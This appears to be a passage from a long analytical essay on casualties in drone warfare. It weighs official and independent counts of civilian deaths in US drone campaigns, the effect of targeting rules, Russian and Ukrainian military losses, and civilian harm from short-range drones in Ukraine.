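Accuracy does not protect civilians if they depend on the target to survive. In 1991, American aircraft hit Iraq's power stations with considerable precision, cutting off electricity to water pumps, sewage plants and hospitals. According to Shaw's figures, indirect deaths among Iraqi civilians far outnumbered direct ones because of this kind of damage.

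## Civilian deaths in the American drone campaigns

For more than twenty years, the United States has carried out drone strikes with much the same two aircraft, the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. Over that time, presidents and generals have tightened and loosened the rules for strikes. The record therefore helps to separate the drones' effect on civilians from the effect of the rules, although secrecy has left large gaps in it.

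In November 2002 a Predator drone killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, the first known American drone strike away from a battlefield. The CIA began a secret campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2004, and strikes in Somalia followed. According to New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), President George W. Bush ordered 48 strikes in Pakistan, Obama 353 and Trump 13, and nobody has documented an American strike there since mid-2018. In Afghanistan the military flew armed drones openly, alongside crewed aircraft and ground troops.

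The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, collected reports of American strikes in all four countries. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) gives the Bureau's totals for 2002 to 2020 as 10,000 to 17,000 people killed, including 800 to 1,750 civilians. The Bureau's Afghan records also include attacks by crewed aircraft.

### Who the dead were

In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, claimed that the strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in about ten months. The government published its first count in July 2016. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) reports that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants between January 2009 and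 the end of 2015. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) notes that these figures cover crewed aircraft and special forces raids as well as drones.

The Bureau had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same period. But in its article on the release, now hosted by Airwars, the Bureau noted that the two sides nearly agreed on the total number of people killed. The government's minimum was 2,436 and the Bureau's was 2,753.

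The figures don't show whether the Bureau found deaths the government had missed or both counted the same deaths and classified them differently. The Bureau's minimum count was 317 deaths higher than the government's, and its minimum for civilians was 316 higher, which would fit with the Bureau having found people the government had missed. But the top of the government's range was 2,697 deaths, almost as many as the Bureau's minimum. If the higher figure is right, differences in who was classified as a civilian would explain most of the gap in civilian deaths.

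ODNI gave two main reasons for trusting its own labels. It said American analysts have intercepts, video and informants that may show an apparent civilian belonged to an armed group, and that armed groups plant false stories in the local press, which independent counts partly rely on.

Larry Lewis, who spent years studying civilian casualties for the American military, explains why the official count could still be too low. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) describes a July 2008 airstrike in Deh Bala, Afghanistan, in which American forces mistook a group of people walking to a wedding for fighters. A military spokesman denied residents' reports of dead civilians, and the military accepted them only after residents had found and identified the bodies. A crew that mistakes civilians for fighters will also record them as fighters, and watching the wreckage from the air rarely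 corrects the mistake. Soldiers could sometimes check on the ground in Afghanistan, but almost never in Pakistan's tribal areas.

Many CIA attacks were "signature strikes", in which crews targeted men for behaving like militants, without knowing their names. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later showed otherwise. ODNI denied this in 2016. But an official whom Raman and colleagues describe as the author of Obama's targeting policy told them that "the U.S. figures undercount civilian casualties".

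Independent counts of civilian deaths also differ widely. In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, Grut and Shah (2012) re-examined the news reports that three tracking organisations had used for Pakistan in 2011. They found reports of 72 to 155 civilian deaths, with names for 52 of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted 68 to 157, the Long War Journal 30, and New America 3 to 9. The two lower counts drew on fewer sources and were sometimes not updated after a newspaper corrected a figure. Grut and Shah do not present their own count as the true toll, because journalists could rarely enter the area, relied on unnamed Pakistani officials, and had no common definition of a militant.

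Part of the gap between the counts disappears when people of uncertain status are classified the same way. New America recorded at least 258 civilians killed in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013, and another 198 people whose status it could not establish. Lewis and Vavrichek add the two groups together, because the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Their total of 456 is close to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's minimum of 416. Pakistan's government told a UN investigator that drones had killed at least 400 civilians and probably 200 more.

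### Ten times the risk in Afghanistan

Lewis also had access to classified records of air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The military released only a summary of his study, and Derek Gregory quoted its main finding on his blog, Geographical Imaginations (2013). Lewis found that drone strikes had "close to the same number of civilian casualties per incident as manned aircraft", but were about ten times as likely to harm civilians per engagement.

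The two halves of the finding are consistent once the terms are defined. The Pentagon would not explain the terms, but Lewis did in a message that Gregory published on Geographical Imaginations. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that kills or injures at least one civilian. Drone engagements therefore harmed civilians much more often than engagements by crewed aircraft, but the incidents were about equally bad.

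*The Guardian* reported that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties, which is a different claim. Drones accounted for only 5 or 6 percent of the weapons aircraft released over Afghanistan in that period.

| Invented figures | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 950 | 50 |
| Share that harm civilians | 2% | 20% |
| Civilian casualty incidents | 19 | 10 |
| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
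| Civilian casualties | 76 | 40 |

Drones harm ten times as many civilians per engagement, but crewed aircraft harm almost twice as many in total because they carry out 19 times as many engagements. The rate per engagement still matters when deciding which aircraft to buy or send. At these rates, all 1,000 engagements would harm 800 civilians if drones carried them out and 80 if crewed aircraft did.

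Lewis found that most incidents in Afghanistan began with misidentification, and he does not think the aircraft was to blame. The misidentification took two main forms. Crews misread what people were doing, mistaking farmers digging drainage ditches for men burying bombs and farm tools for rifles, or they assumed that everyone near a known fighter was a fighter too.

In February 2010, a Predator crew watching Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, decided that two vehicles were carrying Taliban towards an American special forces team. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed that it was hostile too. Helicopters then attacked all three and killed between 15 and 21 civilians. A count based on which aircraft fired would attribute these deaths to crewed aircraft, although the mistake began with people watching a drone's video. Gregory asks whether Lewis's statistics allow for this, since many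 crewed strikes relied on drones to find and follow the target.

The other cause Lewis names is training. In an article that Gregory quotes, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict write that drone operators and analysts had received limited training in how to avoid harming civilians. Commanders wanted more flights, and training took time away from flying.

The finding counts against the prediction that drones spare more civilians than jets do, but it does not settle the question because the summary does not show whether drones and jets had similar jobs. If commanders gave drones the harder task of hunting small groups of men in villages, that might explain some of the difference. A sceptic on Duck of Minerva doubted that the comparison applied to the full range of drone missions. Lewis limited the tenfold figure to one country and one period, although he expected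 the causes to persist elsewhere unless somebody dealt with them.

A comparison between drone campaigns supports his explanation. CNA, the research organisation where Lewis worked, reported in 2014 that drone strikes in Pakistan were more likely on average to harm civilians than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. Both campaigns used the same kind of aircraft, so the difference must come from something else, such as the CIA's procedures, the choice of targets or the lack of troops on the ground to check what had happened.

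### Drones and jets in different wars

Micah Zenko, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similarly unfavourable result in *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes*, using only the government's published figures. He divided 90 civilian deaths, the midpoint of ODNI's range, by 473 strikes, which gave 0.19 civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft did most of the bombing, the military admitted to 119 civilian deaths in 12,354 strikes, or about 0.009 per strike. By this measure, a strike outside a war zone killed about 20 times as many civilians as one in Iraq or Syria.

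Zenko called the figures for Iraq and Syria "simply unbelievable" in a war where fighters and civilians were so mixed together. He also noted that Central Command could count a series of attacks in one place as a single strike; one such strike destroyed 283 oil trucks.

A few months earlier, Barela and Plaw (2016), in *The Precision of Drones*, had raised several objections to an earlier version of the comparison. One is that both campaigns mixed aircraft types and the official data do not separate them. Drones carried out about 95 percent of the strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, while crewed aircraft released 93 percent of the weapons in Iraq and Syria. Even a few non-drone strikes can distort the comparison. In December 2009, cruise missiles launched from a ship killed as many as 41 civilians in Yemen, and treating all the strikes there as drone strikes attributes those deaths to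 drones. But even if ODNI counted all 41, removing them from Zenko's figure still leaves about 0.10 deaths per strike, ten times the rate in Iraq and Syria, so the mixture can't explain the whole gap.

Under-reporting explains more of the gap. By mid-2016 the military had acknowledged 41 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, where Airwars counted 1,422. The official count for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia was closer to the independent ones, partly because officials had had years to review those strikes. Using independent minimum counts throughout shrinks the gap from twentyfold to fivefold, with crewed aircraft killing about 0.10 civilians per strike in Iraq and Syria and the mostly drone campaigns killing about 0.49 from 2009 to 2015.

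The choice of years accounts for the rest. Barela and Plaw averaged the minimum counts from three tracking organisations for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

| Year | Strikes | Civilian deaths (minimum) | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55 | 94 | 1.70 |
| 2010 | 117 | 42 | 0.36 |
| 2011 | 86 | 57 | 0.66 |
| 2012 | 103 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 2013 | 56 | 23 | 0.40 |
| 2014 | 48 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2015 | 45 | 2 | 0.05 |

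The bombing of Iraq and Syria began in August 2014, when the drone campaigns had already become much less deadly for civilians. From then until June 2016, the mostly drone campaigns killed 0.067 civilians per strike, a third fewer than the 0.099 killed in the mostly crewed campaign in Iraq and Syria. That result is fragile too, because the drone figure is based on about nine deaths in 130 strikes, and five more deaths would have reversed the comparison. The settings also differed, since Islamic State held territory and front lines, while targets in Pakistan and Yemen usually lived among civilians.

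Afghanistan in 2015 shows even more clearly how unreliable such rankings are, because one attack determined whether drones or crewed aircraft had the higher casualty rate. Drones carried out 91 of the 135 American strikes that the Bureau recorded there and caused 14 of at least 60 civilian casualties. Most of the rest came in October, when a crewed gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. Without that attack, crewed aircraft would have harmed about four civilians in 43 strikes, a lower rate than the drones'. Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, admit that no source is wholly reliable for either kind of aircraft.

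### Near certainty

In May 2013 Obama announced four conditions for strikes outside war zones. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials needed near certainty both that they had the right person and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The earlier standard, reasonable certainty, had allowed some civilian deaths. Under the new one, officials gave less weight to suspicious behaviour and more to identifying the target, and commanders, lawyers and policy staff checked each plan more thoroughly.

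Raman and colleagues tried to measure the rule's effect in Pakistan using the Bureau's records. Civilian deaths were falling anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the rule with changes that had other causes. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend line to the monthly deaths before a cut-off date and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. If everything else that affects civilian deaths changes gradually, a sudden gap should be the effect of the rule.

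They found that civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month, or about 2 per strike, and that the share of the dead who were militants rose by about 20 percentage points. The number of strikes, the number of militants killed and the weather did not change suddenly, as would be expected if the rule caused the drop. To estimate how many people would have died without the rule, they assigned the later strikes death tolls drawn at random from strikes that Obama had authorised before the change. They concluded that the rule had saved about 320 lives.

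The weak point is the cut-off date of July 2011, almost two years before the announcement. Officials had told the researchers in interviews that the standard came into use 18 to 30 months before Obama's speech. One senior official also said at the time of the announcement, in another Bureau article now on Airwars, that the guidance largely codified existing practice. But according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Tightens Drone Rules*, from November 2011, officials disagreed about whether that year's White House review had changed much. Some described a "new phase", while others said that the bar had always been high.

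The interviews point to a period of about a year, and the researchers used the casualty data to choose the month. A test for breaks in the series put one between May and August 2011, and they then measured the size of the break at that point. This is partly circular, since a cut-off chosen because deaths fell there will show a fall there. Moving the cut-off month by month, as they also did, does not solve the problem, because July 2011 would give the strongest result whatever caused the drop.

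One attack may have contributed a lot to the estimated fall in July. On 17 March 2011 a drone strike hit a meeting of elders in Datta Khel and killed about 40 people, most of them civilians according to local accounts. The method gives the most weight to months close to the cut-off, so the March deaths raise the fitted line before the cut-off and make the fall look steeper.

The estimate is also uncertain. On the paper's most cautious test, a drop of 12 deaths would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time if nothing had changed. Widening the window from 22 months on each side to 48 shrank the drop to between 8 and 10 deaths and raised that probability to 14 percent. An analysis of individual strikes showed no sudden drop, so the figure of 2 per strike comes from monthly averages.

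The paper's own totals suggest a more gradual change. Using the midpoints of the Bureau's ranges, strikes killed an average of about 2.3 civilians each before July 2011, 0.8 between then and the announcement, and 0.1 afterwards. Lewis and Vavrichek found that the improvement began even earlier. About two thirds of the strikes in Pakistan killed civilians before 2008, about a third in 2008 and 2009, and about 13 percent from 2010 onwards.

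Stricter rules are a plausible reason for much of this decline, because officials tightened them gradually over the same years. But the missiles and cameras also improved, militants changed their habits, and the CIA had already killed many of the most dangerous leaders, so later targets may have justified less risk. Raman and colleagues acknowledge the last two possibilities but respond that the number of strikes did not change suddenly. This is evidence against another sudden cause in July 2011, but not against a gradual one. The estimate of 320 lives saved therefore looks too high, because it assumes that without the rule, strikes would have kept killing as many civilians as they had in Obama's first two and a half years.

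### Rules before machines

This evidence supports a fourth position in the dispute over automated warfare, which is that the rules and intentions of the people using a weapon matter more than the weapon itself. Lewis states this most directly, writing that minimising civilian casualties depends less on the choice of aircraft than on the whole process of training, planning, checking and learning from mistakes.

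The best support comes from cases where the rules changed but the weapons mostly stayed the same. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Lewis, JCOA, 2013), a study for the Joint Staff, describes how the NATO-led force in Afghanistan began to track every incident and revise its guidance in 2009, after which it caused fewer civilian casualties. In Iraq, American troops at checkpoints and in convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. The number dropped significantly after General Peter Chiarelli had his forces study why these shootings happened. Most of these incidents did not involve drones.

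Drones still affect which rules an army can follow. In May 2016 operators followed the Taliban leader Mullah Mansour until his car was alone on a Pakistani highway and then killed him. Barela and Plaw doubt that a crewed aircraft could have done it as well. A rule that demands near certainty would forbid most strikes by a pilot who passes over the target in seconds, but a drone crew can wait until a strike meets that standard. Drones make such a strict rule practical, but an army can still choose a looser one. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed a man's car for hours, mistook him for a bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

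It is less clear whether strict rules put soldiers at greater risk. Lewis found no apparent rise in the NATO-led force's own casualties, and no loss of effectiveness, after it tightened its guidance. If he is right, Walzer's dispute with Kasher and Yadlin over how much risk soldiers should take to protect foreign civilians would seldom arise in practice. Raman and colleagues, however, write that General Stanley McChrystal's attempt to reward "courageous restraint" failed because it saved civilians but increased American casualties. Outside war zones there are usually no American troops nearby to protect, so the near-certainty standard is much easier to accept.

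### How the rules came loose

The weakness of the position is that a government can change its rules faster than its weapons, often in secret. Obama's rule had gaps from the beginning. It did not cover "areas of active hostilities", a label the White House itself applied to Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. A classified annex also let the CIA ignore the imminent-threat condition in Pakistan. Chesney (2015), in *Waiving the "Imminent Threat" Test for CIA Drone Strikes in Pakistan?*, understands that the CIA still needed near certainty that no civilians would be injured or killed.

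In 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish a yearly count of strikes and deaths outside war zones. Common Dreams (2016) noted that the next president could rescind the order. ODNI published figures for 2016, and Trump cancelled the requirement in March 2019. Trump had already replaced Obama's targeting rules in 2017. The new rules still generally required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but for some countries they kept that standard only for women and children and lowered it to reasonable certainty for men.

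President Biden tightened the rules again in 2022. That year the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, and Congress required it to have a centre for civilian protection, which did much of what Lewis had recommended. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to order strikes outside war zones, and the Pentagon moved to close both the centre and the office that ran the plan. Because the law requires the centre, Hegseth could cut its staff but could not lawfully abolish it.

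Strikes increased in the same period. New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) cites 126 American operations in Somalia in 2025. By comparison, ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) lists 53 strikes in 2016 for all countries outside war zones. From March to May 2025 the United States also bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. One attack killed dozens of African migrants in a detention centre in Saada, according to Houthi officials. Drone strikes on al-Qaeda elsewhere in Yemen continued into February 2026, according to the article *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention* on the campaigning site Antiwar.com. One strike in December 2025 injured a woman and a child.

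Without a reliable count of the dead, no one can calculate whether strikes have killed more civilians on average under looser rules. Publicity had also been one reason for strict rules. Obama said in 2016 that the "noise, attention, fuss" from groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International probably kept officials on their toes, even when he thought the criticism unfair.

In Somalia, the public now has little information about American strikes beyond the military's initial assessments. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* quotes announcements by the American command for Africa. After a strike near the port of Bosaso on 29 March 2025, the command's initial assessment was that the strike had killed several Islamic State members and harmed no civilians. The military had made the same initial assessment at Deh Bala.

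## Soldiers' deaths where both sides have drones

The attackers lost almost no one in the American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen or in the bombing of Kosovo, but they also left almost all the ground fighting to others. Drones protect an army less when it has to take territory, even if the enemy has few of them. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh and won in about six weeks. By its own count it still lost about 2,900 soldiers, while the Armenian side lost roughly 3,800.

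Both armies in Ukraine have enormous numbers of drones. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 short-range drones at Ukrainian positions in June 2026, and that Ukraine was launching about 50% more. If drones reduced soldiers' deaths even when the enemy also had them, the effect should be visible there.

### Counting the dead

The best figures for Russia come from stolen records. On 1 November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, announced that they had broken into Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. They gave journalists its database of deaths, which lists details such as age, occupation and cause of death, but no names. Mediazona's journalists removed duplicates, leaving about 11.7 million deaths of all kinds, then checked the data against court rulings, the national register of inheritance cases and their own list of named war dead (*Leaked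 Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026). In *Каждые пять минут на войне с Украиной погибает один российский военный*, an analysis for the outlet iStories, Феоктистов (2026) identified soldiers mainly by an occupation code for military service and by causes of death such as blast injuries.

Officials had registered the deaths of at least 490,000 Russian soldiers by the end of September 2026, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026). That is a minimum, because soldiers whose bodies have not been recovered may stay on the missing list for years. To estimate the rest, Meduza and Mediazona used methods that insurers use to predict unfiled claims from how long earlier claims took to arrive. For example, if officials usually register half of a month's deaths within a year, and they have registered 10,000 for that month after a year,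 the real number is probably about 20,000.

This method goes wrong when the delays change, and Russia has simplified the procedure for declaring a missing soldier dead. Estimates from the same leak therefore differ, as Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) explains. iStories estimated 611,000 deaths, excluding anyone a court had declared dead. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated 670,000, and Meduza more than 720,000.

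Subtracting older estimates from these would not give an accurate figure for deaths in 2026. In May, Meduza's *Dead souls and counting* (2026) put the toll at 352,000 up to the end of 2025. Another 350,000 deaths in nine months is implausible, since Ukraine's General Staff claimed 432,519 Russian casualties of every kind for 2026 up to late November (Rannou, *Russia breaks yearly troop losses record in Ukraine at 432,519 casualties*, 2026). Most of the increase must come from missing soldiers whom the earlier method left out.

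There is no similar leak for Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* estimates 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainian deaths up to December 2025. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 15, 2026* (2026) reports a former Western official's much lower estimate of Ukrainian casualties. The table also includes the names Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) has confirmed from public sources, a later CSIS estimate summarised by The Debrief, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's official tally in *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026).

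| Estimate | Up to | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediazona, named dead | November 2026 | 286,000 deaths | – |
| Meduza, registered deaths | September 2026 | 490,000 deaths | – |
| Meduza, including unregistered deaths | September 2026 | over 720,000 deaths | – |
| CSIS | December 2025 | 275,000–325,000 deaths, 1.2 million casualties | 100,000–140,000 deaths, 500,000–600,000 casualties |
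| CSIS, in The Debrief | June 2026 | up to 450,000 deaths, 1.4 million casualties | 525,000–625,000 casualties |
| Former official, in Russia Matters | February 2026 | 1 million casualties | 250,000–300,000 casualties |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | November 2026 | 1.64 million "losses" | – |

Casualty figures are less reliable than death figures because a soldier who recovers, returns to the front and is wounded again can be counted twice, and the Ukrainian tally does not separate killed from wounded. Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is losing 50,000 soldiers a month* (2026) argues that some Western estimates are based on manipulated data. Even by the lowest figures, the war has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers while both sides were automating it.

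### What the drones' share shows

Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official quoted in Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?*, estimates that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Euromaidan Press attributes up to 90 percent to short-range drones alone. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said drones killed or wounded 156,735 Russian soldiers between December 2025 and April 2026, about 31,000 a month. The General Staff's count for 2026 averages about 40,000 casualties a month, which would make the drones' share 78 percent. But CSIS estimates just over 30,000 a month, which would mean drones caused every Russian casualty.

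All of these shares come from Ukrainian officials, former officials or media. The leaked Russian records cannot be used to check them, because shells, mines, bombs and drones all kill by explosion or shrapnel. Meduza's *Blasts and shrapnel account for 92% of recorded Russian military deaths* (2026) reports that iStories found explosions and shrapnel caused 92 percent of recorded military deaths and gunfire 1.3 percent.

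Even an exact figure for drones' share of casualties would not show that they had raised the total. Suppose artillery causes 800 of an army's 1,000 casualties one year and drones cause 100. The next year drones cause 800 and artillery 100, and the total is still 1,000. Drones' share has risen from 10 to 80 percent, but they have only replaced shells. Drones raise the total if they hit soldiers whom other weapons would have missed, and lower it if they make an army give up attacks that would have caused more casualties.

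Hospital records come closest to a before-and-after comparison. According to Russian Life (2025), Radio Liberty obtained a Russian military database from a deserter and found a jump in wounded soldiers in late autumn 2023. The deserter attributed the jump to Ukraine's growing use of short-range drones. But the database also shows surges during major Russian offensives, including the one at Avdiivka that began in October 2023, so the drones, the offensive or both could explain the jump.

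### Why moving became deadly

An artillery crew fires at a place and usually needs several shells to hit anything small, so a soldier who hears the first one can take cover or run. A drone pilot can target a particular soldier and follow if that soldier moves. Camera drones watch the ground day and night, and a short-range drone is cheap enough to use against one soldier. The danger therefore spreads from the trenches to every road and path that leads to them, as far back as the drones can fly.

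Soldiers have to cross this strip, which they call the "kill zone", to bring in food and ammunition, relieve each other and carry out the wounded. Suppose each kilometre on foot carries a 1 percent chance of being hit. The risk on a round trip is then about 4 percent if the strip is 2 kilometres deep, and about 21 percent if it is 12 kilometres deep, the distance the rescue robot near Pokrovsk had to cover. An ordinary vehicle crosses faster but is easier to see. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Russian short-range drones have in effect barred such vehicles from supply runs, troop rotations and evacuations near the front.

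Drones also attack evacuation teams, so an injured soldier may lie for hours without treatment. iStories found that about half of the Russian dead had died of blood loss. In March 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky cited intelligence assessments that 62 percent of Russian casualties were now deaths. A source in his office put the figure at about 35 percent before 2025. If both figures are right, 30,000 casualties would have included about 10,500 deaths before 2025 and would include 18,600 now. Drones could therefore raise the death toll sharply without hitting more soldiers.

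In large conventional wars, three to five soldiers have usually been wounded for each one killed, according to Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general. That ratio makes deaths about a fifth of casualties. Between December 2025 and June 2026, CSIS's upper estimates of Russian losses rose by 200,000 casualties, including 125,000 deaths. Deaths were about 62 percent of that increase, the same share as in Zelensky's figure, though CSIS may have relied on some of the same assessments.

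Russian data also give some support. RFE/RL's *Затрёхсотился* reports that, according to figures from a health forum in St Petersburg, the share of severe injuries among wounded Russian soldiers rose from 21 to 40 percent in 14 months. Military doctors named slower evacuation as a possible cause. The share could also rise if fewer lightly wounded soldiers went to hospital.

Neglect may partly explain why the death rate was high to begin with. Melnyk says Russian commanders put little value on their soldiers' lives and would not risk others to fetch the wounded. Dara Massicot, an analyst quoted by Tufts University, found that Russian evacuation had not improved since the invasion began, whether the army was attacking or defending. But if evacuation was always poor, it alone cannot explain why the death rate has risen. Drones are a more likely reason for the increase.

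### What robots took over

Ukraine has responded by sending ground robots across the strip instead of people. The robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August, and they completed a record 31,398 in October. Farrell writes that the vast majority are supply runs but gives no exact split. The rest include evacuation, attacks, reconnaissance, laying and clearing mines, and launching drones. If the brigade that Bidochko described were typical, about 29,800 of the October missions would have been for supply or evacuation and about 1,600 for other purposes.

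The defence ministry says that robots make it possible to minimise the risk to people, but Farrell gives no estimate of lives saved. A rough one would multiply the number of missions by the chance that a soldier would have died doing each one, but nobody outside the army knows that chance. If one mission in 100 would have cost a life, robots saved about 310 lives in October, and if one in 1,000, about 30.

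The number of missions is also a poor guide to how many dangerous journeys people no longer make. A robot carries less than a truck, so several missions may replace one truck journey, and commanders may send robots on errands for which they would not have risked anyone. Units also earn points for successful missions and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to log as many as possible. On the other hand, a supply party often has several people in it, so avoiding one journey can keep several people out of danger. The count of journeys avoided also leaves out the wounded who survive because a robot reached them.

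Attacks by robots raise the same difficulty. Axe reports that 28 armed robots, with no soldiers alongside them, took part in the assault that Russian drones defeated. If 28 infantrymen had attacked and failed in the same way, many would have died. But a commander might not have ordered infantry to attack at all, and then using robots would have saved no lives.

Drones also attack ground robots. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213, so at least one of the counts is wrong. If the claim about supply runs is right, robots spare soldiers only as long as an army can replace them faster than the enemy destroys them.

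### Assaults, recruits and a front that hardly moves

Russian losses are heaviest when and where Russia attacks. *A regiment a day* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military counted 16,130 Russian casualties in one week of autumn 2026, the worst week of the war by its count, and blamed repeated frontal assaults by infantry. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) links the surge to heavier Russian operations ahead of peace talks. The Financial Times used the Rosstat leak to work out where soldiers had died, and found that almost a third died around Avdiivka and Pokrovsk, two towns that Russia spent months attacking, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). Drones fly along the whole front, so their presence alone would not produce such a cluster.

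Russia can keep attacking because it keeps recruiting soldiers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Invisible veterans* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 1.2 million people signed military contracts between late 2022 and early 2026. A larger army also has more soldiers at risk of being killed. The Russian force in Ukraine grew from around 180,000 in February 2022 to more than 500,000, while earlier estimates by Meduza and Mediazona put annual deaths at some 20,000 in 2022 and roughly 93,000 in 2024. Deaths rose more than fourfold while the force nearly tripled, so the size of the army explains much of the increase but probably not all of it. Recruitment may now be falling behind. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026) reports that CSIS put recruitment at about 27,000 a month in 2026, fewer than the monthly casualties.

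Artillery and a static front can kill on this scale without drones, as they did in the First World War. In Ukraine, Russian forces have advanced only metres a day in major offensives, according to Small Wars Journal's *CSIS Report* (2026), so attackers spend a long time within range of every weapon. But drones are one reason the front is static. They can spot tanks and infantry gathering for a breakthrough long before the attack begins, so armies send small groups forward on foot instead. Some deaths that look like the result of bad tactics are therefore partly due to drones, and nobody has separated the two causes.

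The best evidence that machines can protect soldiers even against an enemy who also has them comes from Ukraine's casualties. CSIS's estimates imply that Ukraine suffered 11,000 to 13,000 casualties a month up to the end of 2025, but about 4,000 a month in the first half of 2026, while Russia was launching large numbers of drones. Over the same period, the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties rose from between 2:1 and 3:1 to nearly 8:1. Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies quoted by the Kyiv Independent, says Ukraine is trying to keep fewer soldiers at the front and relying more on uncrewed systems.

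That fall depends on the difference between two rough estimates. CSIS raised its casualty estimate by 25,000 in six months, but the estimate's range is 100,000 wide, so a modest correction to either report could double the monthly figure or reduce it to zero. Ukraine's lead in drones also seems too small to explain the ratio, since launching 50% more drones would not obviously cause eight times the casualties. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from Ukraine being on the defensive, because soldiers in dugouts are harder to hit and easier to treat than soldiers crossing open ground. If Ukraine's casualties stayed low during a large offensive of its own, that would suggest the machines explain more of the ratio.

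## Civilian deaths from cheap drones in Ukraine, Sudan and other wars

The strip along Ukraine's front that soldiers call the "kill zone" contains villages, bus routes and parts of cities. Civilians who stayed there shop, garden and travel to work within range of the drones that attack soldiers. Ukraine is the best-documented case of civilian harm from cheap drones because the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verifies civilian casualties and sorts many of them by weapon. The mission's figures are minimum counts.

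Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, according to HRMMU's *Deadly Drones* (2025). They caused very few casualties in 2022, but monthly casualties doubled in July 2024 and kept rising. Over about a year, the drones' range grew from around 10 kilometres to around 30, which put more towns within reach.

Drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same period of 2025 (Farge, 2026, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*). They killed more civilians in those six months than in the first 38 months of the war. July had the highest toll of any month up to then, with 111 killed and 710 injured (Frontliner, 2026, *The drone sees its target*).

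### Drones, missiles and glide bombs

Weapons of all kinds killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218 in Ukraine from January to October 2026, according to HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). Total casualties were 63 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, while deaths were 39 percent higher.

| October 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
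| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |

Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 2,518 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the totals in HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026). Short-range drones accounted for 1,126 of the additional casualties, or 45 percent, but for 200 of the 274 additional deaths. HRMMU names long-range weapons as the main cause of the rise, but it is counting deaths and injuries together.

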